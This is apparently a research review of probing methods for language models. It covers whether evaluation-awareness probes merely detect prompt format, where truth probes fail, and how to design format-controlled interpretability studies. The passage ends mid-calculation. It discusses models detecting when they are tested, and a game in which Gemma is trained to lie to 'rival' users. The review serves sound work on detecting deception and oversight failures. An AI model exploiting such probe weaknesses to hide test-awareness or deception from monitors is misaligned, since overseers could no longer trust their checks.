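*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated a prompt's context (test or ordinary use) from its format (benchmark or conversational). Benchmark questions served as tests in benchmark format, and users' messages served as ordinary use in conversational format. For ordinary use in benchmark format, Devbunova had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For tests in conversational format, Devbunova used the first turns of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

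Devbunova then trained two probes on the last token's activations in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The standard probe used only the two usual combinations, and the four-cell probe used all four. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each layer 24 probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Four-cell probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | test | benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
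| First turns from MuTual | test | conversational | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Users' messages | ordinary use | conversational | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | ordinary use | benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe followed the format in all four cells, like the probe in the two-coordinate toy example. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and users' messages. Formal language doesn't explain it either. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the messages in an academic tone without changing their structure, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

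Small layout details affected the probe's classifications. Some of the first rewrites contained leftovers such as a filled-in "Answer:" field, and the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. After Devbunova removed the leftovers, the figure rose to 94% or 95%.

This experiment shows what goes wrong when researchers train a probe on benchmarks and chats. It does not replicate Nguyen and colleagues' main probe, which they trained on yes/no questions in a single format. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues came closer to testing Nguyen's method in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026). They trained probes on separate pairs of prompts and applied them to Devbunova's dataset in ten Gemma models. The AUROC at the best layer was between 0.63 and 0.75, so the probes may detect something besides format. But the average over layers was between 0.46 and 0.60,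 and choosing the best of 25 to 47 layers would raise the score even if the probes detected nothing.

### What the model itself takes for a test

Whether 94.5% is an error rate depends on what the probe is supposed to measure. A person would probably take a user's request with four answer options for an exam question. Nayan and colleagues asked models directly whether prompts in Devbunova's dataset came from tests. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model that Devbunova had probed, was right about more than 90% of the real benchmark questions and almost none of the rewritten requests. The standard probe therefore agrees with the model's answers on these prompts. It may be detecting a real judgement that the model bases on format. If so, the probe would be a reasonable way to tell whether the model takes a prompt for a test, but a poor way to tell whether the prompt actually comes from one.

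The MuTual prompts contain only the first turn of a dialogue, without the rest of it or the question about it, so they give the model little reason to suspect a test. Devbunova acknowledges that they only approximate a conversational test. The standard probe classified none of them as tests, and a probe that perfectly measured the model's awareness of being tested might well do the same.

The four-cell probe's score of 100% on the same prompts is therefore suspicious. Devbunova held back 20% of the prompts for testing, but they came from the same collections as the training prompts. The probe could have learned to recognise the MuTual dialogues by their style or shorter length, or to recognise DeepSeek-V3's rewrites.

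A linear probe has no difficulty combining such clues. Let $\mu_1$ to $\mu_4$ be the mean activations for the four cells. To put any two cells on one side of a boundary and the other two on the other side, the probe needs a direction w and an offset b that satisfy

$$w \cdot \mu_i + b = y_i \qquad (i = 1, \dots, 4)$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for the first two cells and −1 for the others. As long as the four means don't lie in one plane, a solution exists for every way of pairing the cells. If the prompts cluster tightly around their means, the probe can therefore also separate benchmark questions and users' messages from MuTual dialogues and rewritten requests, a grouping with no common context or format. Training a probe on that grouping would be a useful check. If it were just as accurate, the four-cell probe's accuracy would say little about context.

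Devbunova's results on other data give some reason to expect this. AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests for safety testing, but the four-cell probe classified none of 920 prompts from them as tests. The 8-billion-parameter model may not distinguish these prompts from ordinary requests. But a probe that had learned only to recognise the collections it was trained on could fail in the same way.

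In Gemma 2 9B Instruct, Nayan and colleagues found that a probe for test prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 when they changed the instructions around the prompts, while the model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. They present this as evidence that the representation doesn't depend on format. However, the changes they describe add the same text, such as a request to answer in a particular layout, to both test prompts and ordinary ones. Any difference in format between the two groups remains, so the probe could still be using it.

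### Removing the source also removes the label

Sahoo and colleagues tried to remove the effect of format after collecting the activations. Their probe identified reasoning types with perfect accuracy, using 250 items from each of LogiQA 2.0 (deductive), ARC-Challenge (inductive) and αNLI (abductive). At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers, the activations formed three well-separated clusters. Accuracy was still nearly perfect when the researchers kept only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, so a probe can use differences other than the number of options. For example, LogiQA items include a passage, while ARC items are science questions.

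They then used ridge regression to predict each activation h from three features: the benchmark it came from, the number of options, and the length of the model's response. Subtracting the prediction $\hat h$ leaves a residual, and they trained the probe again on these residuals:

$$r_i = h_i - \hat h_i$$

Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, essentially the 33.3% expected from guessing among three equally common types. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format accounts for the entire separation.

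The regression would have produced this result whatever the probe detected, because every deductive item comes from one benchmark and every inductive item from another. Suppose that one coordinate has values of 4 and 6 on two deductive items and 9 and 11 on two inductive ones. A regression on the benchmark predicts the means, 5 and 10, which leaves residuals of −1 and +1 for both types. This removes the difference of 5 between the means, even if the model used that coordinate to represent deduction and induction.

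The argument also covers logistic regression, which Sahoo and colleagues used for their probe. With three equally common types, a classifier with all its weights at zero gives each type a probability of 1/3. The slope of its loss with respect to the weights for type k is then

$$\sum_i \left(\tfrac{1}{3} - y_{ik}\right) r_i = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_i r_i - \sum_{i \in k} r_i$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 if item i belongs to type k and 0 otherwise. If the residuals average zero within each type, both sums on the right are zero. No small change to the weights improves the fit, and because this loss has no separate local minima, no large change does either. The best linear probe is one that ignores the activations. Ridge regression shrinks its predictions a little, so the averages aren't exactly zero in practice, but the result should still be close to chance.

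Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the benchmark may have removed genuine signal, and suggest removing only option count and response length. That would remove less, but it wouldn't separate format from reasoning either. Only the abductive items have two options, so removing option count also removes the average difference between abductive reasoning and the other two types. Any remaining separation between the deductive and inductive items could still come from their topics or wording. Separating format from reasoning would require items that test different types of reasoning in the same format, which no adjustment to these activations can supply.

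### An option count that should predict more

Sahoo and colleagues report that a classifier trained on the number of options alone reached 33.3% accuracy, but this number appears to be wrong. They take it as confirmation that the probe could easily exploit option count, yet a classifier that always gave the same answer would also score 33.3%.

The number of options should allow an accuracy of about two thirds. All 250 items with two options are abductive, so the classifier can get all of them right. The other 500 are half deductive and half inductive, and choosing either type for all of them gets 250 right:

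$$\frac{250 + 250}{750} = 66.7\%$$

The correct figure would strengthen the researchers' case, since it means that a feature unrelated to reasoning predicts the label fairly well. But the mistake is also a reason to be cautious about the rest of the analysis.

### Steering between types of reasoning

A steering experiment provides evidence that doesn't depend on the regression. If the directions between the clusters control how the model reasons, adding one should have a different effect from adding a random vector of the same length. Sahoo and colleagues tested this on at most 15 tasks that the model had got wrong. The model solved 40.0% of them with the direction between two clusters added, and an average of 31.7% across 20 random directions.

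With so few tasks, the gap amounts to about one extra correct answer. Five of the 20 random directions apparently did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives

$$p = \frac{5 + 1}{20 + 1} = 0.286$$

To get a p-value below 0.05, the chosen direction would have had to beat all 20 random directions. The test provides no evidence that the direction matters, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The number of tasks solved is also an indirect measure of whether the type of reasoning changed. The researchers report that such changes were about as frequent with the chosen direction as with random ones.

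They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, somewhat above the chance rate of 33.3%. Sahoo and colleagues infer that the model uses much the same strategy throughout. They may be right, but their similarity measure could miss real differences because it relies on the model's own activations and a single description of each type.

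A probe that identifies the benchmark perfectly will also identify the reasoning type perfectly. So even without these results, the original probe's 100% accuracy would not be evidence that the model represents types of reasoning. The experiment leaves open whether it does.

### Truth probes on questions with and without options

Truth is easier to separate from format, because researchers can write true and false answers in the same layout. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on true and false statements about six topics, such as cities and classes of animals. They then used the probes in Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each paired once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and on trivia questions from TriviaQA, for which the model had written short answers without seeing any options.

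The probes transferred to both formats and generally did better when the prompt contained worked examples. On MMLU, they performed almost the same whether all five examples were correct or three were wrong. Probes trained on MMLU generally did worse than those trained on statements.

A fixed difference between formats can't produce this result. If moving from statements to questions adds the same vector f to every activation, a probe with direction w gives each answer the score

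$$w \cdot (h + f) = w \cdot h + w \cdot f$$

The last term is the same for right and wrong answers, so it doesn't change their ranking, and the AUROC depends only on ranking. But the term can still push all the scores above or below the threshold that separates "true" from "false". A probe may therefore rank answers well in a new format and still classify many of them wrongly.

Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter the trivia answers. Of all the answers, 55.29% were correct. The probe classified 80.26% of the answers as true, and 64.06% of those were correct. These figures imply that the probe rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. The filter was a useful improvement, but most of the wrong answers still passed.

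Even in the same format, right and wrong answers can differ in ways other than truth. For example, right answers might more often be familiar names. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes how to avoid this by balancing the training labels so that correctness can't be predicted from the answer alone. Bao and colleagues didn't apply this control or test whether the model uses the direction that their probes read.

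Other studies found that transfer depends on how far the new text departs from the old:

- In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes transferred well from statements to short conversations that ended with a lie, but very poorly to longer conversations in which the lie came earlier.
- *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested probes for invented facts in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on long answers were less than 0.05 behind on short answers (in AUROC), while probes trained on short answers were about 0.10 behind on long ones.
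- *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports widespread failures when researchers moved probes between tasks.

The location of the false claim may matter more than whether the prompt lists options. Bao and colleagues probe the last token, and in their questions the answer comes at the end. In a longer conversation, the last token may have little to do with an earlier lie. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the wording of instructions also affects transfer.

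### When truth coincides with something else

A truth probe can fail even when the format stays the same. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions. In Llama 2 7B the probes did no better than chance on any of the six topics, while in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct they beat chance on all six. Such failures may occur because, in affirmative statements, truth coincides with whether the words are associated. A probe that detected the association between "Paris" and "France" would correctly label "Paris is in France" as true, but would also label "Paris is not in France" as true.

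In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses the term "perfect aliasing" for two labels that agree on every training example. The experiment uses a simple game in which the prompt gives the value of a flag, either 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the wrong value to a rival.

| User | Flag | Answer that the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
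| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally prompts, the true value and the required answer are always the same. A researcher who trains a "truth probe" on these prompts gets exactly the same probe as one who trains a "required-answer probe", because the activations and the labels are identical. On rival prompts the two labels are opposites. If s is the probe's score, then, leaving ties aside,

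$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = P(s_{\text{flag}=1} > s_{\text{flag}=0}) = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{required}}$$

The two AUROCs therefore always add up to 1. An AUROC of 0.1 for truth is the same result as an AUROC of 0.9 for the required answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it gave rivals the wrong value every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally prompts had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival prompts, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival prompts scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value could still be decoded from them. The ally probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival prompts, and Jayabahu didn't test how much of the improvement came from the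 extra data.

The mixed probe avoids a weakness of Devbunova's four-cell probe. Each of Devbunova's cells contains only tests or only ordinary prompts, so recognising the cell is enough to give the right label. In Jayabahu's game, matched ally and rival prompts differ by one word, and both values of the flag appear with each type of user, so recognising the type doesn't help. The required answer and the type of user together determine the true value, but no weighted sum of the two can separate 0 from 1 in all four rows of the table.

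Jayabahu also assigned two new letters to the values 0 and 1 in each prompt, so that a preference for one letter couldn't be mistaken for knowledge of the flag. Gao and colleagues' steering vectors had no such control.

Aliasing leaves it unclear what a probe detects, but the probe may still detect the right concept. In two other models, which gave rivals the same value regardless of the flag, probes trained on ally prompts scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival prompts. Good results on more ally prompts can't show what a probe detects either. For one wording of the instructions in Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared a newly trained probe with one trained on a different wording. Both were 100% accurate on ally prompts, but their AUROCs for truth on rival prompts were 0.080 and 0.986.

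The game is much simpler than the situations where a truth probe would be useful. The prompt states the value of the flag, so the mixed probe may be detecting a copy of that text instead of something the model inferred. Jayabahu also tried a version where the model had to infer the value, but none of the models reliably deceived rivals.

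## How far a probe's score depends on the prompts behind it

A probe's score can depend heavily on the wording of its training prompts, as it did for Jayabahu's truth probes. This matters most when researchers use probe scores to compare models, because a difference between two scores could come from the prompts rather than the models. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much of the variation in one widely used score comes from the models and how much from the prompts.

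### Two studies of awareness and model size

Noël's test case is the claim that larger models are more aware of being tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, probed 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that awareness grows with size as a power law. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models of up to 32 billion parameters and found no such law. In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen2.5, it rose and fell with no clear pattern.

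Both studies followed Nguyen and colleagues and built a direction at every layer from the same 203 yes/no questions about being evaluated. They then scored 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The "testing" prompts are multiple-choice questions, while the "deployment" prompts are real user requests, such as one for a lecture about the critical path method. Prompt format is therefore confounded with the testing and deployment labels in the test set, whatever prompts the researcher uses to build the probe.

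Chaudhary and colleagues reported the best result over all layers ℓ, measured as a distance from chance:

$$\text{score} = \max_\ell \left|\mathrm{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5\right|$$

An AUROC of 0.7 and one of 0.3 both give a score of 0.2. The score therefore measures how well a direction separates the two groups, but not whether it points towards "test" or away from it.

A third study suggests these results are fragile even when the models and the method stay the same. Nayan and colleagues used the same kind of probe on a subset of the same prompts. Their AUROC rose from the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to the 9-billion one (from 0.675 to 0.755 in the base models and from 0.687 to 0.707 in the instruction-tuned ones), whereas Manek's fell. For Llama 3.2, the two studies' scores are nearly the same, at 0.860 and 0.873 for the smaller model and 0.696 and 0.694 for the larger.

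### Thirty-six pairs of framings

Noël used framings, short passages that describe the model's situation, instead of yes/no questions. Six describe an evaluation, such as a trial monitored by human supervisors, and six describe deployment (ordinary use), such as a private chat. Noël combined each framing with the same task text, then subtracted the mean activation for each deployment framing from the mean for each evaluation framing. This gives 36 directions per model, which can differ only because of the framings, since the task text is identical.

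The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the 36 pairs. All three pairs use the monitored trial as the evaluation framing. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the parameter count.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
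| Production API | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that awareness grows with size if they used the agent framing, but that it declines if they used the private chat. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94.

With only four models, a correlation can be large even when the scores differ little. The +0.94 reflects a score increase of less than 0.05. The −0.82 comes entirely from the smallest model, since the other three scores are within 0.002 of each other. Noise alone could also produce both signs. If each pair's slope were random, there would be an 83% chance that every evaluation framing had both positive and negative slopes across deployment framings.

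To check for noise, Noël split the test prompts into halves and calculated each pair's slope on both. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776. A standard correction for using only half the prompts gives

$$\frac{2 \times 0.776}{1 + 0.776} = 0.874$$

The slopes are therefore largely repeatable for a given pair of framings. But both halves used the same four models, so other models of the same sizes could have different slopes.

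The range also depends on the framings Noël wrote, which differ in meaning as well as wording. A monitored trial and a leaderboard are different kinds of evaluation, so a model might represent them differently for good reason. Close paraphrases would probably have produced less variation. Noël replies that the correlations from both published studies fall within the range of the 36 pairs, but this is a weak defence because almost any correlation would fall between −0.99 and +0.94.

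### Variance components and the generalizability coefficient

Generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, divides the variance in a set of scores into variance components, one for each source of variation. Noël's analysis compares models across framings and items that another researcher could reasonably have chosen differently.

A framing that raises every model's score equally adds to the framing component and leaves the ranking of the models unchanged. The ranking can change when a framing raises some models' scores more than others', which adds to the model-by-framing component. In the table above, the ranking changes under the private chat framing, where the smallest model comes first.

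The generalizability coefficient estimates how well a ranking of the models would hold up under other framings and items. For k framing pairs and n blocks of items, it is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{mf}^2/k + \sigma_{mi}^2/n + \sigma_{res}^2/(kn)}$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{mf}^2$ and $\sigma_{mi}^2$ are the model-by-framing and model-by-item components, and $\sigma_{res}^2$ is the rest. Suppose the four components are 2, 12, 1 and 5. With one framing pair and one block of items, the coefficient is 2/20 = 0.10. An unlimited supply of items removes the last two terms but leaves the 12, so the coefficient reaches only 2/14 = 0.14. An unlimited supply of framings removes the 12 and the 5, which gives 2/3 = 0.67.

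In the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The coefficient for one framing pair and one block of items was 0.018, far below the conventional standard of 0.80. It would reach only 0.021 with unlimited items, but 0.541 with unlimited framings. The 0.541 limit appears to assume the four blocks of items that Noël used. With one block, the same variance components imply a limit of about 0.22, so adding framings would still raise the coefficient far more than adding items.

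*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the same principle with simulated data in which language models rate students' writing. Running one prompt on one model five times raised the coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78. Four runs spread over two prompts and two models gave 0.88.

Noël's 0.8% is a rough estimate because it comes from only four models. Kishore warns that variances estimated from three or four cases are very imprecise. In the simulated example, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Noël gives no interval for the 0.8%.

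The share also depends on which models a study compares. Noël repeated the experiment on two more model families, including models of up to 32 billion parameters.

| Family | Sizes | Range of correlations | Positive | Models' share of variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

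The Qwen2.5 coefficient is 0.012 here instead of 0.018 because Noël used a slightly different calculation for this comparison. In OLMo-2, 30 of the 36 pairs gave a positive correlation, so a researcher using one pair would usually find that the score rises with size. The main finding therefore comes from the least favourable of the three families. But the coefficient was well below 0.80 in all three, and in each family the score rose with size for some framing pairs and fell for others.

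Details of the analysis also had a large effect. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published descriptions, that differed in choices such as which layers to include, whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces, and how to encode line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component. Such details might explain why Manek and Nayan and colleagues got different results for Gemma 2. Chaudhary and colleagues had already seen a related effect in GPT-OSS 20B, where the default chat template gave a substantially higher score than two alternatives.

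### Directions from different framings

Noël also measured the cosine similarity between directions. It was 0.9995 for two directions built from the same pair of framings but different task texts, and 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, for directions built from different pairs of framings.

The first figure is so high partly because each task text appears in both framings, so most of its contribution cancels in the subtraction. As a result, a single text is enough to recover a direction with a cosine of 0.9925. The published probes depend less on any one text. When Noël repeated the measurement on Manek's questions, which vary in wording, one question gave a cosine of only 0.138, while directions from two halves of the set had a cosine of 0.931. Manek's direction therefore averages over many wordings, although all of them are yes/no questions. Noël's experiment may overstate how much that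 average would change if a researcher rewrote the questions.

About 27% of the variation in Noël's directions was common to all 36 pairs, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing, and 32% was specific to the deployment framing. The common part could represent being evaluated in general, or something else the evaluation framings share, such as a formal tone. A cosine of 0.37 is therefore compatible with a shared concept, as were the low similarities between function vectors from different formats. Averaging all 36 directions and scoring the result would show how well the common part separates the two groups of prompts.

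### Control tasks

Averaging over many framings makes a score more repeatable, but it doesn't show that the score measures awareness. In Kishore's simulation, the language models consistently rated longer answers higher than human raters did. The coefficient didn't reveal this bias because all the models had it.

Control tasks can help show what a probe's score means. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced them for probes that identify a word's part of speech. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them, so its score on the control task shows how much it can achieve without reading grammar from the model. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control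 task.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned the random labels of a control task with 71.2% accuracy, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on parts of speech but 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on parts of speech was therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

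*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends this comparison and warns that a probe with low selectivity may be relying on spurious features. Researchers can also design a control for a particular confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), one control assigns each position in a chain of reasoning a random label, shared by all activations at that position. A probe trained on these labels can succeed only by recognising the position.

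### Directions without evaluation content

Random labels work differently for the evaluation probes, because their directions don't come from the prompts used to score them. Noël therefore kept the procedure and randomised the direction. In Manek's data, each question i has one activation $a_i$ for the answer that means "test" and another, $b_i$, for the opposite answer. The original direction is the average of the differences $a_i - b_i$. For the control, Noël gave each difference a random sign $s_i$, either +1 or −1:

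$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\,(a_i - b_i)$$

About half the differences now point the wrong way, which cancels most of what they have in common. The resulting direction should carry little or no information about evaluation. Noël calls these directions content-free and made 200 for each comparison.

The content-free directions averaged between 70% and 116% of the published score across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt layouts found in Manek's code. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they averaged 0.220 in one layout and 0.203 in the other, compared with a published score of 0.190. One model exceeded its control by at least two standard deviations in the first layout and two others did in the second, so no model did in both.

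The control directions' high scores don't seem to come from traces of the original signal, because random directions unconnected to the questions scored about as well. Some of the control directions may still retain a little of that signal, since random signs rarely cancel exactly.

A likelier reason is that the two groups of test prompts are very easy to tell apart. A classifier that used only the words in each prompt separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "choices" indicated tests, while "write" and "message" indicated user requests. Because the groups differ in so many ways, even an arbitrary direction will probably pick up some of the difference. At a single layer, such directions had a mean AUROC of 0.599, and choosing the best of 24 to 36 layers raises the score further. Devbunova found the same weakness by varying context and format independently, but Noël's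 control shows that a probe can score well even with a direction unrelated to format.

A model may have a concept even if its probe scores close to the control. Noël ran a similar comparison for refusal, using harmful and harmless instructions. Across both concepts, only 3 of 11 model-concept pairs exceeded their controls by two standard deviations. But the refusal scores were already near the maximum, leaving little room for a real direction to beat a random one.

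Steering provides some evidence that directions built from the yes/no questions affect the model more than random ones do. Nayan and colleagues added such a direction at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while the model judged whether transcripts came from tests. The model's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.552, whereas a random vector changed it by only 0.009. The same direction changed how often the model complied with harmful requests by up to 7.5 percentage points. But a random vector doesn't control for a general difference between "yes" and "no", which the questions also contain. Steering with Noël's sign-flipped directions would be a somewhat stricter test, because they come from the same pairs of answers.

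### What remains of the two scaling results

Chaudhary and colleagues' trend of higher scores in larger models passed the only check Noël could apply. The correlation between model size and score was +0.600, so size accounts for 36% of the variation, which is a fairly loose fit for a trend described as a power law. Larger models might score higher simply because they have more layers to choose from, but when Noël corrected for this, the correlation fell only to +0.561. The content-free control would be a stronger test, but it would require running all 15 models, including one with 70 billion parameters.

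Two tables in the files released with one of the two scaling studies appear to have their rows and columns swapped. Whether that study's trend is positive or negative depends on which orientation is correct.

Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of their main analysis. The smaller ones had unusually high scores, which the researchers attributed to contamination, meaning the models might have seen the test data during training. Manek looked for signs that models had memorised the test prompts and found none. Noël reasoned that contamination should raise the small models' scores under any framing, but the small models outscored the larger Qwen2.5 models in only 18 of 36 pairs. This doesn't rule out contamination, but it shows the pattern can depend on the framing. Excluding a family that doesn't follow the trend also makes the trend look more general than it may be.

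Manek's main positive finding was that the best layer for the probe moves from late in small models to early in large ones. In Qwen2.5, it was 97% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter model but 2% of the way through the 14-billion-parameter one. Noël found that many layers score almost equally well, so the best one can change with the choice of items. Resampling the items moved the best layer across 26% of the layers in the median model and 83% in the most extreme case.

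The other studies give mixed support for Manek's result. Like Manek, Chaudhary and colleagues found that the best layer of Qwen2.5 32B was layer 2. But in Gemma 2 9B, Manek's best layer was almost the last, while Nayan and colleagues' was layer 4. Even if the shift is real, it may have little to do with awareness. A 64-layer model has done very little processing by layer 2, so a probe that separates the prompts there could simply be detecting the layout of a multiple-choice question. Manek instead suggests that larger models represent the context more abstractly, which makes it available in earlier layers.

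Noël attributes the disagreement between the two studies to their choice of prompts. The experiment shows that prompts can reverse a trend, but not that they did so here, since both studies used the same 203 questions. However, the studies tested different models. Only the Gemma and Llama families appeared in both, and in different generations. The studies may also have differed in chat templates or in the unstated details that had a large effect in Noël's analysis. Running both sets of models through one procedure would show whether any disagreement remains.

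## Designing a comparison that controls for format

Many of the disagreements so far are hard to settle because researchers compared prompts that differ in several ways at once. A study can avoid much of this problem by planning for format from the start. For example, such a study could test the claim that certain of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B represent antonymy.

### What "represent" could mean

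The claim could mean that the heads help the model give antonyms in one format, such as open-ended prompts, or in every format. It could also mean that they carry the relation in the same form across formats, so that a signal taken from an open-ended prompt would also represent "antonym" in a multiple-choice one.

Attention heads can help in every format without carrying a shared signal. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced how small models identify the recipient in a sentence, and repeated the test in four languages. The models reused the same components across languages, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. Conversely, a probe might read antonymy in the same way in every format from heads whose outputs don't affect the answer.

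A researcher should choose between these meanings before running the study, because they need different prompts and tests. A researcher who chooses afterwards can easily test for a signal shared across formats, fail to find one, and then use the same wording to report an effect in one format.

### Building the prompts

The design needs at least three formats and a second concept that applies to the same words. Synonyms are a natural choice. For example, the query could be "spherical" and the options could include "flat", "round" and two other words.

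| Format | Right answer after antonym examples | Right answer after synonym examples |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | flat | round |
| Options listed, answer in words | flat | round |
| Options listed, answer by letter | the letter of "flat" | the letter of "round" |

Both concepts appear in every format, so a probe can't identify the concept by detecting the format. The researcher can also subtract each format's average activation without removing the concept. If each concept came from its own benchmark, that subtraction would remove the concept too.

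The middle row separates two changes that usually occur together. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) noted that multiple choice requires the model to extract an answer from the prompt instead of generating one, and to give it as a letter instead of a word. Their function-vector heads were particularly sensitive to the difference between extracting and generating. Listing the options but asking for the word introduces only the first change, while asking for the letter introduces both.

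The wrong options must make the model use the concept, unlike the random ones that Opiełka and colleagues used. If "flat" and "round" are both options, the model has to use the examples to choose between them. This makes the queries harder, and patching reveals little about a task the model can't do. Researchers can keep only the queries that the model answers correctly in every format, but those will be unusually easy, so they should report how many they dropped.

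Both formats should use the same worked examples in the same order. With four options for each of five examples and the query, the multiple-choice prompts are still 24 words longer than the open-ended ones. Adding 24 unrelated words to the start of the open-ended prompts makes the lengths equal. Adding the options instead would also match the vocabulary, but it would put the answer in the open-ended prompt. The unrelated words might distract the model, so the comparison should also include some open-ended prompts without them.

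Every prompt should end with the same token, such as the colon in "Answer:". This only partly controls for format when one format asks for a letter, because the model is preparing a different kind of output at that token.

The right answer should appear under each letter equally often, and some prompts should use other labels, such as digits. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a bias toward a letter for a bias toward a meaning, as can happen with steering vectors. Balancing the letters cancels this bias on average, but the bias still adds noise to individual results.

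Finally, each format needs several wordings, since adding test items can't make up for using only one wording. Franco and colleagues found that different models are sensitive to different wording changes. GPT-2's circuits changed with the order of the names in a sentence, while Pythia 160M's changed with smaller differences in wording. Davidson and colleagues had a language model write up to 200 short and 200 longer instructions for each task, then used the five that worked best. Selecting instructions this way gives a clear signal, but the results apply mainly to wordings that suit the model.

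These controls quickly increase the number of runs needed. With 100 queries, two concepts, four wordings per format and four positions for the right answer in each list, the study has 7,200 prompts. Patching all 1,024 heads one at a time on every prompt would take about 7.4 million runs.

Gradient-based estimates take much less compute than exact patching but are noisier. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small varies from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation of the exact effects was often about half their mean, while that of the estimated effects often exceeded the mean. A reasonable compromise is to use estimates to pick a long list of heads and then patch those heads exactly, although this misses any head that the estimates missed.

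### Corrupting the prompt and measuring the answer

For activation patching, the clean prompt can contain antonym examples and the corrupted prompt synonym examples, with the same query and options. Both are natural prompts with a definite right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends this kind of replacement over adding random noise to the input, which may put the model in states it never normally enters. In the paper's search for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

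The choice of words to replace also matters. In a sentence where John and Mary go to the office and John gives away a book, changing the second "John" missed most of the three heads that output the right name. Changing the other names revealed all three with almost every technique. Similarly, swapping antonym examples for synonym examples will find heads that respond to the relation, but it may miss heads that process the query word, "spherical". A second test that changes the query would help find those.

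Raw probabilities are a poor way to compare formats because they start from different levels. Suppose that patching one head raises the right letter from 25% to 50%, and patching another raises the right word from 1% to 3%. The changes in log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} - \ln\frac{0.25}{0.75} = 1.10, \qquad \ln\frac{0.03}{0.97} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} = 1.12$$

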